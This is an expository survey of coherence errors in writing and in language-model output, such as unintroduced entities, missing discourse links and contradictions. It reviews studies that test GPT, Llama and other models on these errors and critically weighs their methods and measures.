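A pronoun can have several possible referents and still be clear. If "it" becomes "he" in the last example, the pronoun could refer to either John or Bill. Most readers will choose Bill, because people hide car keys from drunk drivers. The error occurs only when readers have no reason to prefer one candidate over the other, or when there is no candidate.

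### Hard cases

**Famous people.** A news article can mention Barack Obama without explaining who he is, and SNaC's instructions exempt well-known people for this reason. Whether a mention is an error therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. Someone who knows Dickens will recognize Mr. Darnay, but a summary is mainly for people who haven't read the book. A sensible test is whether the intended readers could identify the person or place. SNaC has no separate label for unintroduced places because its summaries mostly put fictional people in real settings. A mention of Paris needs no explanation, but a fantasy novel's capital city might.

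A text that has mentioned a house can refer to "the kitchen" without introducing it, because readers know that houses have kitchens and understand that this one belongs to that house. Linguists call this bridging. Maimon and Tsarfaty count bridging as one of the referential links that make two sentences cohesive, so an annotator shouldn't mark "the kitchen" as an error. Bridging also works with time. "The following month" makes sense only in relation to a date the text has already given.

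Some bridging inferences are easier for readers than others. After "a house", readers easily accept "the door", might pause at "the swimming pool", and need an explanation for "the dungeon". In SNaC's example of a missing reference, "her husband's suicide", readers readily accept that a woman called Mrs. Morrison has or had a husband, but they don't expect a suicide, so the phrase sounds as if they had missed something.

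**Stories that open in the middle of the action.** Suppose a story begins, "She put the knife back in the drawer before he came in." The woman, the man and the knife are all new, yet the writer treats them as known. Fiction readers expect the story to explain later who these people are. The opening is an error only if that explanation never comes, so an annotator has to read on before deciding. CoheSentia's raters, who couldn't read ahead, might well have marked it as an error, whereas the proofreaders who worked for Chang and colleagues could read the whole summary. Withholding a name is also harder to justify in a plot summary than in a story, since people read a summary to find out what happens.

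Readers may supply a missing fact themselves. In another of SNaC's summaries, Gabriel Oak's reputation as a shepherd makes it hard for him to find work, but the summary doesn't explain why. Later Bathsheba decides to manage "the farm", although the summary hasn't mentioned that she has one. Only one annotator marked each of these phrases. The others may have assumed that Gabriel had a bad reputation and that Bathsheba had a farm.

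Annotators agree least about missing references to events and objects. Among *SNaC*'s crowd workers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10 for these gaps, compared with 0.69 for characters who were never introduced. Part of the difference arose because workers marked slightly different parts of the same phrase, but correcting for this raised the lower figure only to 0.22. A missing event is harder to spot than a new name because the reader has to notice that the text relies on something it never described. Gaps can still be real when annotators disagree about them. When the researchers examined Gabriel's reputation and Bathsheba's farm, they concluded that both met their definition.

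### Tests on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama

A model that writes "the dog" when there is no dog may have failed to account for a word such as "doesn't". Schuster and Linzen tested this on four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and on the largest GPT-3. They measured the probability each model assigned to a given continuation, rather than asking the models questions.

Their first experiment used pairs of contexts such as "John owns a dog" and "John doesn't own a dog". One continuation, R, referred to the dog ("It has a red collar"). A control continuation, N, suited both contexts ("It's not a big deal"). For each context C, they computed

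P(R | C) / (P(R | C) + P(N | C)).

The control is needed because one context may have a single very likely continuation, which leaves little probability for others. Comparing R with N corrects for this. If the model distinguishes the contexts correctly, the ratio should be higher when the dog exists.

For negation, "want" and "fail to", it was higher in almost all of the 16 pairs. For "doubt", all five models performed at about chance. The human participants were not fully consistent either. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many preferred the continuation that it is very noisy at night, apparently because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt. The models may have succeeded with negation only because they learned that sentences with "not" often precede phrases like "it's not a big deal".

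The second experiment removed this shortcut by putting two things in one context, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat." The model had to prefer a next sentence about the dog to one about the cat. Each context had four versions, which swapped the animals and the order of the two halves. People chose the expected continuation almost every time. GPT-3 did better than GPT-2 but was well short of the human level. It got all four versions right for only slightly more than half of the items, compared with about one in sixteen for random guessing. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions for 52.3 percent of items, so for those items its choice did not depend on which animal existed. GPT-3 did so for 7 percent.

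These results concern sentences that the researchers wrote and that a model might never produce. The researchers therefore also had GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 continue each context with a sentence beginning with "The", and a linguistics student checked what these sentences referred to. About 21 percent of the references in GPT-3's sentences, and 22 percent in GPT-2's, were to the thing that didn't exist. In one case the context said that Chris "failed to knit a bag", and GPT-3 continued, "The bag is not stuffed." These rates are weak evidence about ordinary prose, because every prompt mentioned something nonexistent and the continuation had to start with "The". Some of the references may also be harmless, since "The bag was too difficult" would be a reasonable way to continue.

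### Which property of entities caused trouble

The second experiment showed that the models were unreliable but not why. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, separated four things that a writer has to get right:

- **Existence:** "the dog" requires that there is a dog.
- **Uniqueness:** "the dog" requires that there is only one.
- **Plurality:** "the dogs" requires more than one.
- **Novelty:** each new use of "a dog" introduces another dog.

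They combined four contexts with a singular and a plural continuation:

| Context | "The dog is very cute" | "The dogs are very cute" |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't | Fits | Odd |
| Mark owns a dog but John doesn't | Fits | Odd |
| John and Mark each own a dog | Odd | Fits |
| Neither owns a dog | Odd | Odd |

A model should assign a higher probability to each of the three fitting combinations than to each of the five odd ones, which gives 15 comparisons. The 16 sets of sentences, with eight combinations each, gave 128 examples. Zhu and Frank tested three sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3, Meta's openly available models, and two older-style OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. They also collected ratings from 80 people.

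All the models did almost perfectly on existence and plurality. They had trouble when John and Mark each owned a dog and the next sentence was about "the dog". People rated the context with only John's dog above the one with two dogs in 75 percent of cases. Of the seven models, only the largest Llama 3 did better than chance on this comparison, and the larger Llama 2 models did worse than the smaller ones.

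The models may have made this error because they hadn't learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, or because they treated John's dog and Mark's dog as the same animal. Zhu and Frank favor the second explanation, a failure of novelty. They point out that the models preferred "the dog" to "the dogs" when only one man owned a dog, but this is weak evidence because it mainly shows that the models didn't predict a plural. A further experiment gives better evidence, since accuracy rose significantly when the context said that Mark owned "a different dog". If the models hadn't learned uniqueness, stating that there were two dogs shouldn't have helped. The models probably treat the same noun as referring to the same thing, a shortcut that usually works. The equivalent error in a story would be to mention two letters from different people and then write "the letter" without indicating which one.

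The models were also more likely to refer to a dog from the nearer half of the context, and Zhu and Frank found the same tendency when they reanalyzed Schuster and Linzen's results. People did this too, so it isn't a fault in itself.

The follow-up by Zhu and colleagues used four small Llama 3 models and the same two OpenAI models. With "every", the Llama models made the expected choice about 75 percent of the time, while people almost always did. Double negation was harder. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means that he did own one, so the text can go on to say where it was. Two of the Llama models gave that continuation a lower probability after the double negative than after a plain "didn't own a cow". Starting the continuation with "in fact" helped most models with the double negative, but then all of them also gave it a higher probability after the plain negative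 than after the plain statement that the farmer owned a cow. People's choices hardly changed. The models were evidently influenced by which words tend to occur together as well as by what the sentences meant.

### Newer models

These tests require the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Zhu and colleagues note that companies don't provide these for many of their newer models, which is why the study left out GPT-4o. Researchers have to test such models by asking them questions instead.

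*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tested GPT-5 and several smaller models on bridging, where a phrase depends on an earlier one, as "the door" depends on "a house". In one task, the models were given an English document with a bridging phrase marked and had to name the earlier phrase. GPT-5 got 39 percent right when the prompt included worked examples. In another task, a yes-or-no question about whether a phrase was a case of bridging, it scored 54 percent. It scored 75 percent when judging whether two marked phrases in an English text referred to the same thing, even though the wrong pairs were ones that another program had mistakenly linked. On a sample of 30 questions per task, two human annotators outscored every model on every task.

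The low scores don't show that GPT-5 often mentions things in its stories without introducing them. The questions require applying linguists' categories, and a model could use "the door" correctly without being able to say what the phrase depends on, as most people do. Bu and colleagues also kept their prompts simple and think that better ones might have raised the scores. GPT-5 is also several releases old. The best evidence about what models write still comes from studies in which people marked generated texts.

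### How often the errors occur

In *SNaC*'s summaries of books and films, the most common error for all three systems was mentioning characters who were never introduced. Abrupt scene transitions and unexplained references to events and objects came next. Summaries of 35 to 40 sentences had about 30 coherence errors each, but this total combines the marks of three annotators, who often noticed different errors.

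Chang and colleagues give exact error rates for GPT-4 in 2023 under each of their two methods of summarizing a book. The table shows errors per 100 sentences, and the last row is the sum of their eight published rates.

| Error | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | 7.3 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| All eight types | 21.9 | 12.7 |

Entity and event omissions made up about half of all errors under both methods. These rates are approximate. Other proofreaders who checked the marks agreed with about 80 percent of them, so some of the marked errors were probably acceptable. But only one proofreader marked each summary, and that person will have missed some real errors.

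### Why summarizing in chunks causes omissions

Both methods process a book in chunks. For the summaries in the table, each chunk was about 4,000 tokens long, so an average book had more than 40 chunks.

In **hierarchical merging**, the model summarizes each chunk separately. It then combines neighboring summaries into ones that cover more of the text, with earlier merged summaries as added context, and repeats this until one summary of the whole book is left. Suppose chunk 3 introduces Callista as the hero's mother-in-law and she returns in chunk 40. The model has no access to chunk 3 when it summarizes chunk 40, so it may write "Callista" with no explanation. The merging step can repair this only if the summary of chunk 3 includes that introduction.

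In **incremental updating**, the model works through the book in order and keeps one running summary. At each step it receives the summary so far and the next chunk, and it adds whatever is important. When the summary gets too long, the model compresses it. At chunk 40, the model's input therefore includes what it has already written about Callista.

Chang and colleagues thought this might make incremental updating more coherent, but incremental updating produced about twice as many omissions. They attribute this to its instructions, which are harder to follow because the model has to decide at every step what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganize the summary. Compression probably contributes too. Early in the book Callista may look unimportant, so the model cuts the phrase that explains who she is. When she becomes important later, the model can't go back to chunk 3 to recover the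 explanation.

A comparison with larger chunks supports this account. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, could take chunks of 88,000 tokens instead of 2,048, which reduces an average book from more than 90 chunks to three. With incremental updating, the share of sentences in which GPT-4 found no error of any type rose from 78.6 to 90.9 percent. With hierarchical merging, it hardly changed, from 91.1 to 90.3 percent. If missing context between chunks were the main problem, larger chunks should have helped hierarchical merging too, so repeated rewriting seems to do more damage.

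A model that can read the whole book at once needs neither method, but it still has to select which characters to explain. A summary can also avoid these errors by leaving out people and events it would otherwise have to introduce. The summaries Claude 2 wrote from large chunks tended to neglect the beginning or middle of a book, and one left out the entire first generation of a family saga.

### Do stories have the same problem?

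Two studies of GPT-3 stories seem to disagree about how common these errors are. *SNaC* found almost no introduction errors, whereas Maimon and Tsarfaty found that cohesion errors, a group that includes unintroduced entities, were the most common kind.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, because CoheSentia's cohesion group also includes sentences that fit badly with the earlier text. In "The Unforgiving Road", the story that suddenly switches to an angry man, the sentence before the switch describes a sun that never shone on the road and a wind that "always blew it away". All three raters marked that sentence as a cohesion error, but only for its relation to the earlier text, not for mentioning something new. The size of the cohesion group therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 failed to introduce an entity.

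Definitions can't explain everything, because all three raters marked the angry man as unintroduced, and *SNaC*'s annotators would surely have done the same. The prompts may also explain some of it. *SNaC* used summary openings that had already introduced people such as Miss Manette or John Fenwick and Mr. Morrison, so the model could continue with them. For *CoheSentia* the model was given only a title, so it had to introduce everyone itself and had more chances to get this wrong.

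The models differed as well. SNaC's three stories came from text-davinci-002, a large version of GPT-3. Most of CoheSentia's came from its successor, text-davinci-003, but some came from two much weaker versions, and the published counts combine all three. The weaker models may have made many of the errors. The settings that Maimon and Tsarfaty used to discourage repetition may also have caused some stories to introduce new people and things, although nobody has tested this.

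SNaC's finding is also less secure than it sounds, partly because it rests on only three stories. Another reason is that the researchers name an art collector, Mr. Greene, as the only new character, although the second story also introduces "a man named Gatsby" and mentions the husband of Tom's mistress without first saying that Tom has one. Gatsby is introduced adequately, since the story says that he has married Daisy. The mistress is a closer call because, like "her husband's suicide", she is mentioned as if readers already knew about her, and a strict annotator could have marked this as an error.

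The difference in definitions is the best-supported explanation, and the prompts probably matter too. The evidence doesn't show how much the choice of model contributed. GPT-3 could clearly make introduction errors in stories, but neither study gives a reliable rate for them. To get one, researchers would need the same annotators to apply a single definition to stories and summaries by the same model.

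## Missing or wrong links between sentences and scenes

A text can introduce every person and object properly and still leave readers unsure how one sentence relates to the next. In "Omar sold the bakery. His sister stopped speaking to him", most readers take the sale as the reason for her silence. This causal link between the sentences is a discourse relation. Linguists call a discourse relation explicit if a connective such as "so", "because" or "but" states it, and implicit if readers have to infer it.

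Some connectives are more specific than others. "Because" marks a cause, but readers have to infer the cause in "Omar sold the bakery and his sister stopped speaking to him." Other words can also signal a relation, such as "using" for the means of an action. *Unpacking Ambiguity* (2025) examined 21,435 relations in 16 kinds of text and found that 6.4 percent had both a connective and another signal. The connective in these cases was most often "and".

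### Two systems for naming relations

Mann and Thompson, who wrote the Duryea and Toyota texts, published rhetorical structure theory in 1988. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply it. An analyst cuts the text into small units, usually clauses, and joins neighboring units with a named relation such as cause, contrast or elaboration. The analyst then joins the resulting pieces in the same way until a single tree covers the whole text. In "The harbor froze, so the ferry was late. We slept in the terminal," the first two clauses form a cause and its result, and together they are the cause of the third. In most relations one part, the nucleus, matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it.

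The Penn Discourse Treebank, a large collection of annotated *Wall Street Journal* articles, records individual links between stretches of text without joining them into a tree. Its annotators marked each connective, the two stretches of text it links and the relation it expresses. Where two neighboring sentences had no connective between them, the annotators supplied the one that fitted best. If none fitted, they recorded either that the sentences only mentioned the same entity or that the sentences were unrelated.

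Supplying a connective can reveal a missing link, but it tests only one pair of sentences at a time. The chain about Ronit, Uri and Orit would pass this test at every step, but an analyst who tried to build a tree for the text would be unable to connect the largest parts near the top, because no relation joins them into a whole.

### Following people and things from sentence to sentence

Centering theory, which Barbara Grosz, Aravind Joshi and Scott Weinstein set out in 1995, follows the entities in a text instead of its relations. It can be tried on three sentences:

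1. Nora lent a bicycle to Omar.
2. She had repaired it herself.
3. Omar rode it home.

The theory ranks the entities in each sentence, in English usually with the subject first and the object second. A sentence's center is the entity that ranked highest in the previous sentence among those mentioned again. Sentence 2 mentions both Nora and the bicycle, and Nora ranked higher in sentence 1, so the center is Nora. Sentence 3 doesn't mention her, so its center is the bicycle, although its subject is Omar. This is a "rough shift", in which the center changes and the new center is not the highest-ranked entity in its sentence. The theory predicts that readers would find "Then she painted it green" easier to follow, because it keeps Nora as both center and subject.

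Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata turned this idea into the entity grid, a table that a program can fill in. Each row is a sentence and each column is an entity. Each cell shows the entity's role in that sentence, with S for subject, O for object, X for any other role and a dash if the entity is absent.

| Sentence | Nora | Bicycle | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | X |
| 2 | S | O | – |
| 3 | – | O | S |

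From a collection of well-written texts, the program learns how often each change of role occurs, for example from subject to absent. In the version that *SNaC* tested, the score of a new sentence is

Σ log p(role in this sentence | role in the previous sentence),

with the sum taken over all entities in either sentence. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for subject to absent, 0.2 for object to object and 0.1 for absent to subject. Sentence 3 then gets the logarithm of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.01. Now replace it with "The bank had closed." If the probability of object to absent is 0.7, the new sentence gets the logarithm of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.035, so it beats the sentence that belongs there. These probabilities are invented, but the weakness is real. Entities drop out of good texts all the time, and a grid of grammatical roles contains nothing about why they do. In SNaC's tests the entity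 grid was worse at spotting incoherent sentences than any of the neural models.

### Three errors

**A connective can state the wrong relation**, as in "Dan rarely shows his feelings. So, he wept all through the film." The pronoun is clear and both statements could be true, but "so" presents the weeping as a result of Dan's reserve, when most people would expect the opposite. Changing "So" to "Still" repairs the text. No connective would repair the earlier example of the dead father who decides to smoke a pipe, because its facts contradict each other.

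GPT-4 used the wrong connective in one of the book summaries that Chang and colleagues collected: "Despite her love for him, Deborah is heartbroken by his decision." As the proofreader pointed out, Deborah is heartbroken because she loves him. Chang and colleagues counted wrong connectives as language errors, so there is no separate rate for them. Language errors of all kinds came to fewer than one per 100 sentences.

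**An abrupt change of scene or viewpoint.** GPT-3's summary of *A Tale of Two Cities* switches to Mr. Darnay's trial without warning, changing the people and the setting and cutting off Miss Manette's story just when she wants to travel to France. The human summary makes a bigger jump, but it opens the new scene with "Five years later, in 1780" and then names Lucie Manette and her father as witnesses at the trial. The size of a jump therefore matters less than whether the writer announces it and connects the new scene to the old one.

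Stating the time or place of a new scene isn't always enough to link it to the previous one. One GPT-4 summary moves to its next scene with "In the new settlement, Thea adjusts to her life", but a proofreader still asked why the summary had switched to Thea's perspective.

**An event without its cause or motive.** "The two sisters ran the hotel together for thirty years. One morning Ada set fire to it." The people and the setting stay the same, and readers know what happened but not why. A connective can't supply the reason, so the writer has to add a fact, such as a quarrel or an insurance policy.

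The last two errors can occur together. If Ada is at the reception desk in one paragraph and in prison in the next, the text has skipped both a scene and a cause. Adding "Two years later" would fix the jump but not explain why she is in prison.

### Cuts, lists and unspoken reasons

Novelists often cut from one household to another without explanation, marking the cut with a chapter break or a blank line. Readers expect the two households to be connected eventually. As with a story that opens in the middle of the action, the cut is an error only if the story never connects them. Summaries are harder to judge. Chang and colleagues deliberately included books with several viewpoints and shifts in time, so a summary that jumps may be following its book. But the book marks its jumps with chapter breaks, which a summary of a few paragraphs usually lacks, so the summary's writer has to mark them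 in words.

The items in a list don't need links to each other. The sentences in "Turn off the gas. Lock the back door. Leave the key with Mrs. Bell" share no referent and form no chain of causes, but each is something to do before leaving. Rhetorical structure theory has a relation for items of equal standing, and a Penn Discourse Treebank annotator could supply "and" between them. The same structure is a fault in a story, where readers expect events to lead to one another. *SNaC* reports that the OpenAI researchers who built a book summarizer noticed that its summaries covered the important events but read like "a list of events stapled together".

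Many relations between sentences need no connective. In "The lights went out. A tree had fallen on the power line", the second sentence clearly explains the first. "The bread didn't rise. Ada had used boiling water" is just as clear to readers who know that heat kills yeast, but others may wonder what the water has to do with it. Whether a cause is missing depends on what the intended readers know, as does whether a name needs explaining.

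### When a missing link becomes irrelevance

A sentence can seem irrelevant only because its link to the rest of the text is missing. In "Omar canceled his holiday. He is allergic to cats", readers will probably look for a connection, and the text could supply it by adding that the friend who had offered him a room has just bought two kittens. If the second sentence were instead "He has a cousin in Leeds", and the cousin played no part in the story, saying more about the cousin would only make the digression longer. A writer can distinguish the two errors by adding the missing link and checking whether the sentence then contributes something. If it does, the error was the missing link. Otherwise, the sentence is irrelevant and the writer should cut it.

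Proofreaders similarly ask why something happened when a cause is missing, and what follows from a detail when it is irrelevant. One GPT-4 summary contains the sentence "His father flees, resulting in a chaotic chase on the pier." The sentence states a cause and its effect, but a proofreader asked what the significance of the incident was, and Chang and colleagues classified it under salience. The chase may well matter in the novel, in which case the summary left out its consequences.

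### How common the errors are

Abrupt scene transitions were common in *SNaC*'s summaries from 2022, but annotators agreed on them only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 among the researchers and 0.30 among the crowd workers. A second crowd worker marked only 35 percent of the words that at least one crowd worker marked as part of an abrupt transition.

When workers scored whole summaries for coherence from 1 to 5, their scores also showed almost no correlation with the number of transition errors they had marked. Grammatical errors and unexplained events mattered more. Readers may forgive a jump once they understand the new scene. However, the overall scores are unreliable, since workers hardly agreed on them (alpha was 0.19).

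For GPT-4's book summaries from 2023, Chang and colleagues report these errors per 100 sentences:

| Error | Incremental updating | Hierarchical merging |
|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Causal omission | 2.75 | 1.21 |

This works out at roughly one missing cause per summary with incremental updating and about one in every three summaries with hierarchical merging. The method made less difference to discontinuities. Compression may again partly explain the missing causes, since a summary can lose a "because" clause and still cover the same events.

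### Stories about film images

Counting errors shows where readers stumble. Another approach is to measure how a text is organized and compare it with human writing. Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, did this with stories based on sequences of film images. They took 60 sequences with existing human stories and had five models write a story for each: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, InternVL3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL. People and models had the same basic instructions. Each story has one segment of text per image, and programs computed five measures:

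- **Coreference:** the average number of times the story mentions an entity, divided by the number of entities the program tracks. A story that keeps returning to a few people scores high.
- **Relation variety:** the number of different implicit relations between neighboring segments, divided by the total number of such relations.
- **Topic change:** the share of neighboring segments that have different topics.
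- **Character persistence:** how often neighboring segments mention the same character, divided by the distance between that character's first and last appearance.
- **Character grounding:** how well mentions of characters match their appearances in the images, divided by a general score for how closely the text fits the images.

The researchers passed the values through tanh, which keeps them below 1, and then took both their arithmetic mean and their geometric mean. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the values' product, drops sharply if any one value is low.

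| Writer | Coreference | Relation variety | Topic change | Persistence | Grounding | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
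| Llama 4 Scout | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

People scored highest on every measure except grounding. Their lead was statistically significant over every model on the arithmetic mean, but only over Claude and Llama on the geometric mean. Human stories also had a larger share of causal relations between segments, while most models relied more on temporal ones. A story built mostly on temporal relations gives readers less help in understanding why events happen, though it may also just be describing the pictures in order.

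In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026), who co-wrote the study, summarizes these results and concludes that human narrative is more cohesive and less predictable than the models'. He suggests that this may reflect deeper understanding. The evidence for predictability is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. For Qwen3-VL, human stories had an average perplexity of 13.6, compared with between 3.1 and 4.3 for the models' stories. The human stories were therefore less predictable, but this is little evidence that they were more coherent, since a random string of words is even harder to predict.

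The claim about cohesion depends on what raises the score on each of the five measures. The topic score rises with the number of topic changes, so a story that changes topic at every image would get the top score, though readers might well find it disjointed. The persistence formula oddly gives a character who appears in the first two segments and then vanishes a score at least as high as that of one who is present throughout. The grounding measure divides by the fit between text and images, so a closer fit lowers the score.

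Length also complicates the comparison. The human stories averaged 76 words and the models' 177, and a longer story has room for more entities, which lowers its coreference score. A second round of the study supports this explanation. The researchers gave people and models more detailed instructions that stressed coherence, and the new human stories averaged 165 words. On the 54 sequences used for this comparison, the human coreference score fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.64 to 0.66, so most of that gap disappeared. In the first round, GPT-4o averaged 0.45 and people 0.43 on the three measures other than coreference and topic change.

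The overall ranking nevertheless held in the second round. People averaged 0.48 and GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 0.46. Only Llama had narrowed the gap significantly. The researchers had dropped six sequences because a classifier flagged at least one of the human stories as possibly AI-generated. This precaution was sensible, but it may also have removed genuine human stories that resembled the models'.

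A higher score therefore shows that a story is organized more like the human stories in certain respects. It doesn't show that the story has fewer errors or is easier to follow, because nobody rated the stories for coherence. *Not (yet) the whole story* (2024) uses a more cautious measure for stories about images. It calculates the distance between a model's scores and those of the human story, so scoring above the human value counts against a model as much as scoring below it.

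### Connectives and uniform structure

Studies differ on whether models use more connectives than people. The survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) cites two 2023 papers in which AI text had fewer discourse markers than human text and repeated the same ones more often. It also cites a 2025 paper which found that AI text relied heavily on cohesive devices. Models had changed between 2023 and 2025, and "cohesive devices" is a wider category than connectives.

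A total count of linking words can mislead because it hides differences between individual words. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compared the language of recent scientific papers with a projection of what it would have been without language models. "Additionally" was more frequent than projected in all four fields studied. It only introduces another item, so a text can gain many such words without its reasoning becoming clearer. In artificial intelligence and statistics, "consequently" was also more frequent than projected, but "hence" was less frequent. Scientists wrote these papers with varying amounts of help from AI, so the figures aren't a direct measure of model output.

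Studies of the relations themselves also disagree. Li and colleagues ran an automatic parser based on rhetorical structure theory on news, essays, scientific papers and creative writing. Model-written texts had relatively many relations of cause and elaboration, and human texts had more of time and attribution (saying who said something). Ilinykh and colleagues found the reverse for cause and time. The kind of text probably explains much of the difference, since an essay needs reasons and a story about a series of images already has an order in time. The methods also differ, since Li and colleagues counted relations at every level of a text, including between clauses, while Ilinykh and colleagues counted only implicit relations between neighboring segments.

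There is better evidence that models organize different texts in similar ways. In *QUDsim*, Namuduri, Wu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o divide texts into segments and write the questions that each segment answers. Two segments match if each answers the other's questions. One prompt was for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat. A variant put the Earth at the center of the solar system. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote nearly the same plot for both, a briefing followed by warnings of social collapse, and GPT-4o's story for the first prompt was similar. A human writer answered the first prompt with a series of memories.

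The models' obituaries for different people also resembled one another more than human obituaries did. However, the study had only ten human texts, which were on average more than twice as long as the models'. The method's matches overlapped only modestly with human annotators' matches, with an F1 of 0.38.

Uniformity also appears within single texts. In *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), rhetorical devices were spread more evenly through model-written essays (an evenness score of 0.75) than through essays by two groups of human writers (0.67 and 0.70). *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025) found that differences from human writing in grammar and rhetoric persist in larger models and are greater in models trained to follow instructions. None of this makes an individual text incoherent, and a reader who sees only one of the NASA stories has no reason to complain about its structure.

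The evidence on whether explicit links help readers comes from student essays. *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment* (2025) describes earlier research in which human raters gave lower cohesion scores to essays with more connectives. This doesn't prove that connectives do harm, because weaker writers may use more of them. But under a scoring guide quoted in *Context is Enough* (2025), linking that is "repetitive, mechanical, or faulty" earns only a middling mark, and the top mark requires a variety of effective links. Links across larger stretches of text may matter more to raters. In another study described in *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment*, essays scored higher when neighboring paragraphs shared more content, and lower when neighboring sentences repeated the same verbs.

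## What counts as a contradiction within a text

A text contradicts itself when its assertions cannot all be true at once, as with "Omar sold the bakery" and "Omar never sold the bakery". A connective can clarify the link between two sentences, but it can't reconcile a pair like this. Only assertions count, so a question or a guess can't contradict anything.

The assertions must also concern the same thing. "The ferry sank" and "The ferry reached port" conflict only if they describe the same ferry on the same crossing. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning argued in *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008) that a program looking for contradictions therefore has to work out which sentences describe the same event.

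### Unstated premises

Most contradictions depend on a premise that the text leaves out, and few are as plain as a sentence and its denial. The earlier example of the dead father who decides to smoke a pipe is contradictory only if dead people don't make decisions. In a ghost story they can, so there is no contradiction.

Maimon and Tsarfaty class the dead father example as a conflict with knowledge of the world, and the pair "She just went home. She is here playing games" as a conflict with earlier information. But the second pair, too, is a conflict only if we assume that nobody can be in two places at once and that "here" isn't her home. These assumptions are so obvious that readers don't notice making them.

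Other premises are easier to doubt. In one of the GPT-4 book summaries that Chang and colleagues collected, Proctor marries his brother Malcolm to Cynthia, who is Proctor's mother. A proofreader asked how a mother and son could marry. The objection holds only if the brothers have the same mother and the novel's society forbids such marriages. If Malcolm were a half-brother on the father's side, the contradiction would disappear.

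Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal definition. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story. A statement φ is a continuity error if

(F without φ) ⟹ not φ.

In other words, the rest of the story implies that φ is false. A fuller version adds readers' beliefs to the left-hand side, using an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. Readers carry a belief about the real world into a story if keeping it departs less from reality than giving it up. Readers of Sherlock Holmes can assume without being told that Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because they have no reason to think that the London of the stories differs from the real one in this respect.

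Lewis's example of a contradiction is Dr. Watson's war wound, which is in the arm in *A Study in Scarlet* and in the leg in *The Sign of Four*. Given the belief that Watson had only one wound, each statement implies that the other is false. Both statements are therefore errors under the definition, and it gives no basis for choosing one to change.

It also fails when a story has two unrelated contradictions. Removing any one statement leaves at least one contradiction, and in classical logic contradictory premises imply everything, so every statement in the story would count as an error. Ahuja and colleagues recognize that treating everything as true in a contradictory story is too harsh, since readers can follow the Holmes stories despite their contradictions. An annotator can avoid the problem by looking for the smallest groups of assertions that can't all be true together.

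A contradiction may involve more than two sentences. "Everyone who voted was a member. Ruth voted. Ruth has never been a member" is contradictory, although any two of the sentences are compatible. A program that compares sentences two at a time can't find this kind of contradiction. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) uses the term "conditional contradiction" for the same pattern across documents, where a third document brings two otherwise compatible ones into conflict.

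### Four meanings of "inconsistent"

People use "inconsistent" for at least four kinds of problem. A conflict with an earlier sentence clearly breaches Reinhart's condition.

**A conflict with common knowledge** violates Reinhart's condition only if the text relies on that knowledge. A text that names the wrong prime minister can still describe a possible world. The condition concerns assumptions that readers share, so obscure facts are borderline cases. In the film *Titanic*, set in 1912, Jack mentions fishing in Lake Wissota, a reservoir that didn't exist until 1917, but only viewers who know the lake's history have reason to object.

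Taken literally, the fuller definition from Ahuja and colleagues is too strict about common knowledge. Suppose a horse speaks in one sentence of a fairy tale that otherwise contains no magic. Nothing else in the tale suggests that horses can talk, so readers' ordinary beliefs imply that this one didn't. The sentence would count as an error, although readers of fairy tales wouldn't object to it. An annotator has to judge whether the genre or the story allows an exception to ordinary beliefs. When models retold fairy tales in a modern setting, some kept the magic but didn't have the characters react to it, which Ahuja and colleagues counted as an inconsistency.

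**Conflicting answers to the same question** don't count as a contradiction within a text if they come from separate chats. If a model dates a bridge to 1931 in one chat and to 1934 in another, at least one answer is wrong, but each can be coherent. The two dates count as a contradiction if they appear in the same chat. Confusingly, "self-consistency" is also the name of a technique in which researchers run the same prompt several times and keep the most common answer.

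**A change of tone or style**, such as a formal report that lapses into slang, isn't a contradiction, because it doesn't affect whether the sentences can be true together. A change in a character's feelings is different because it concerns what happens in the story. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) gives the example of a rescue team that searches for a boy "worriedly" in one version of a sentence and "happily" in another. Both descriptions could be true at different moments, or even at the same time if the rescuers enjoy their work but fear for the boy.

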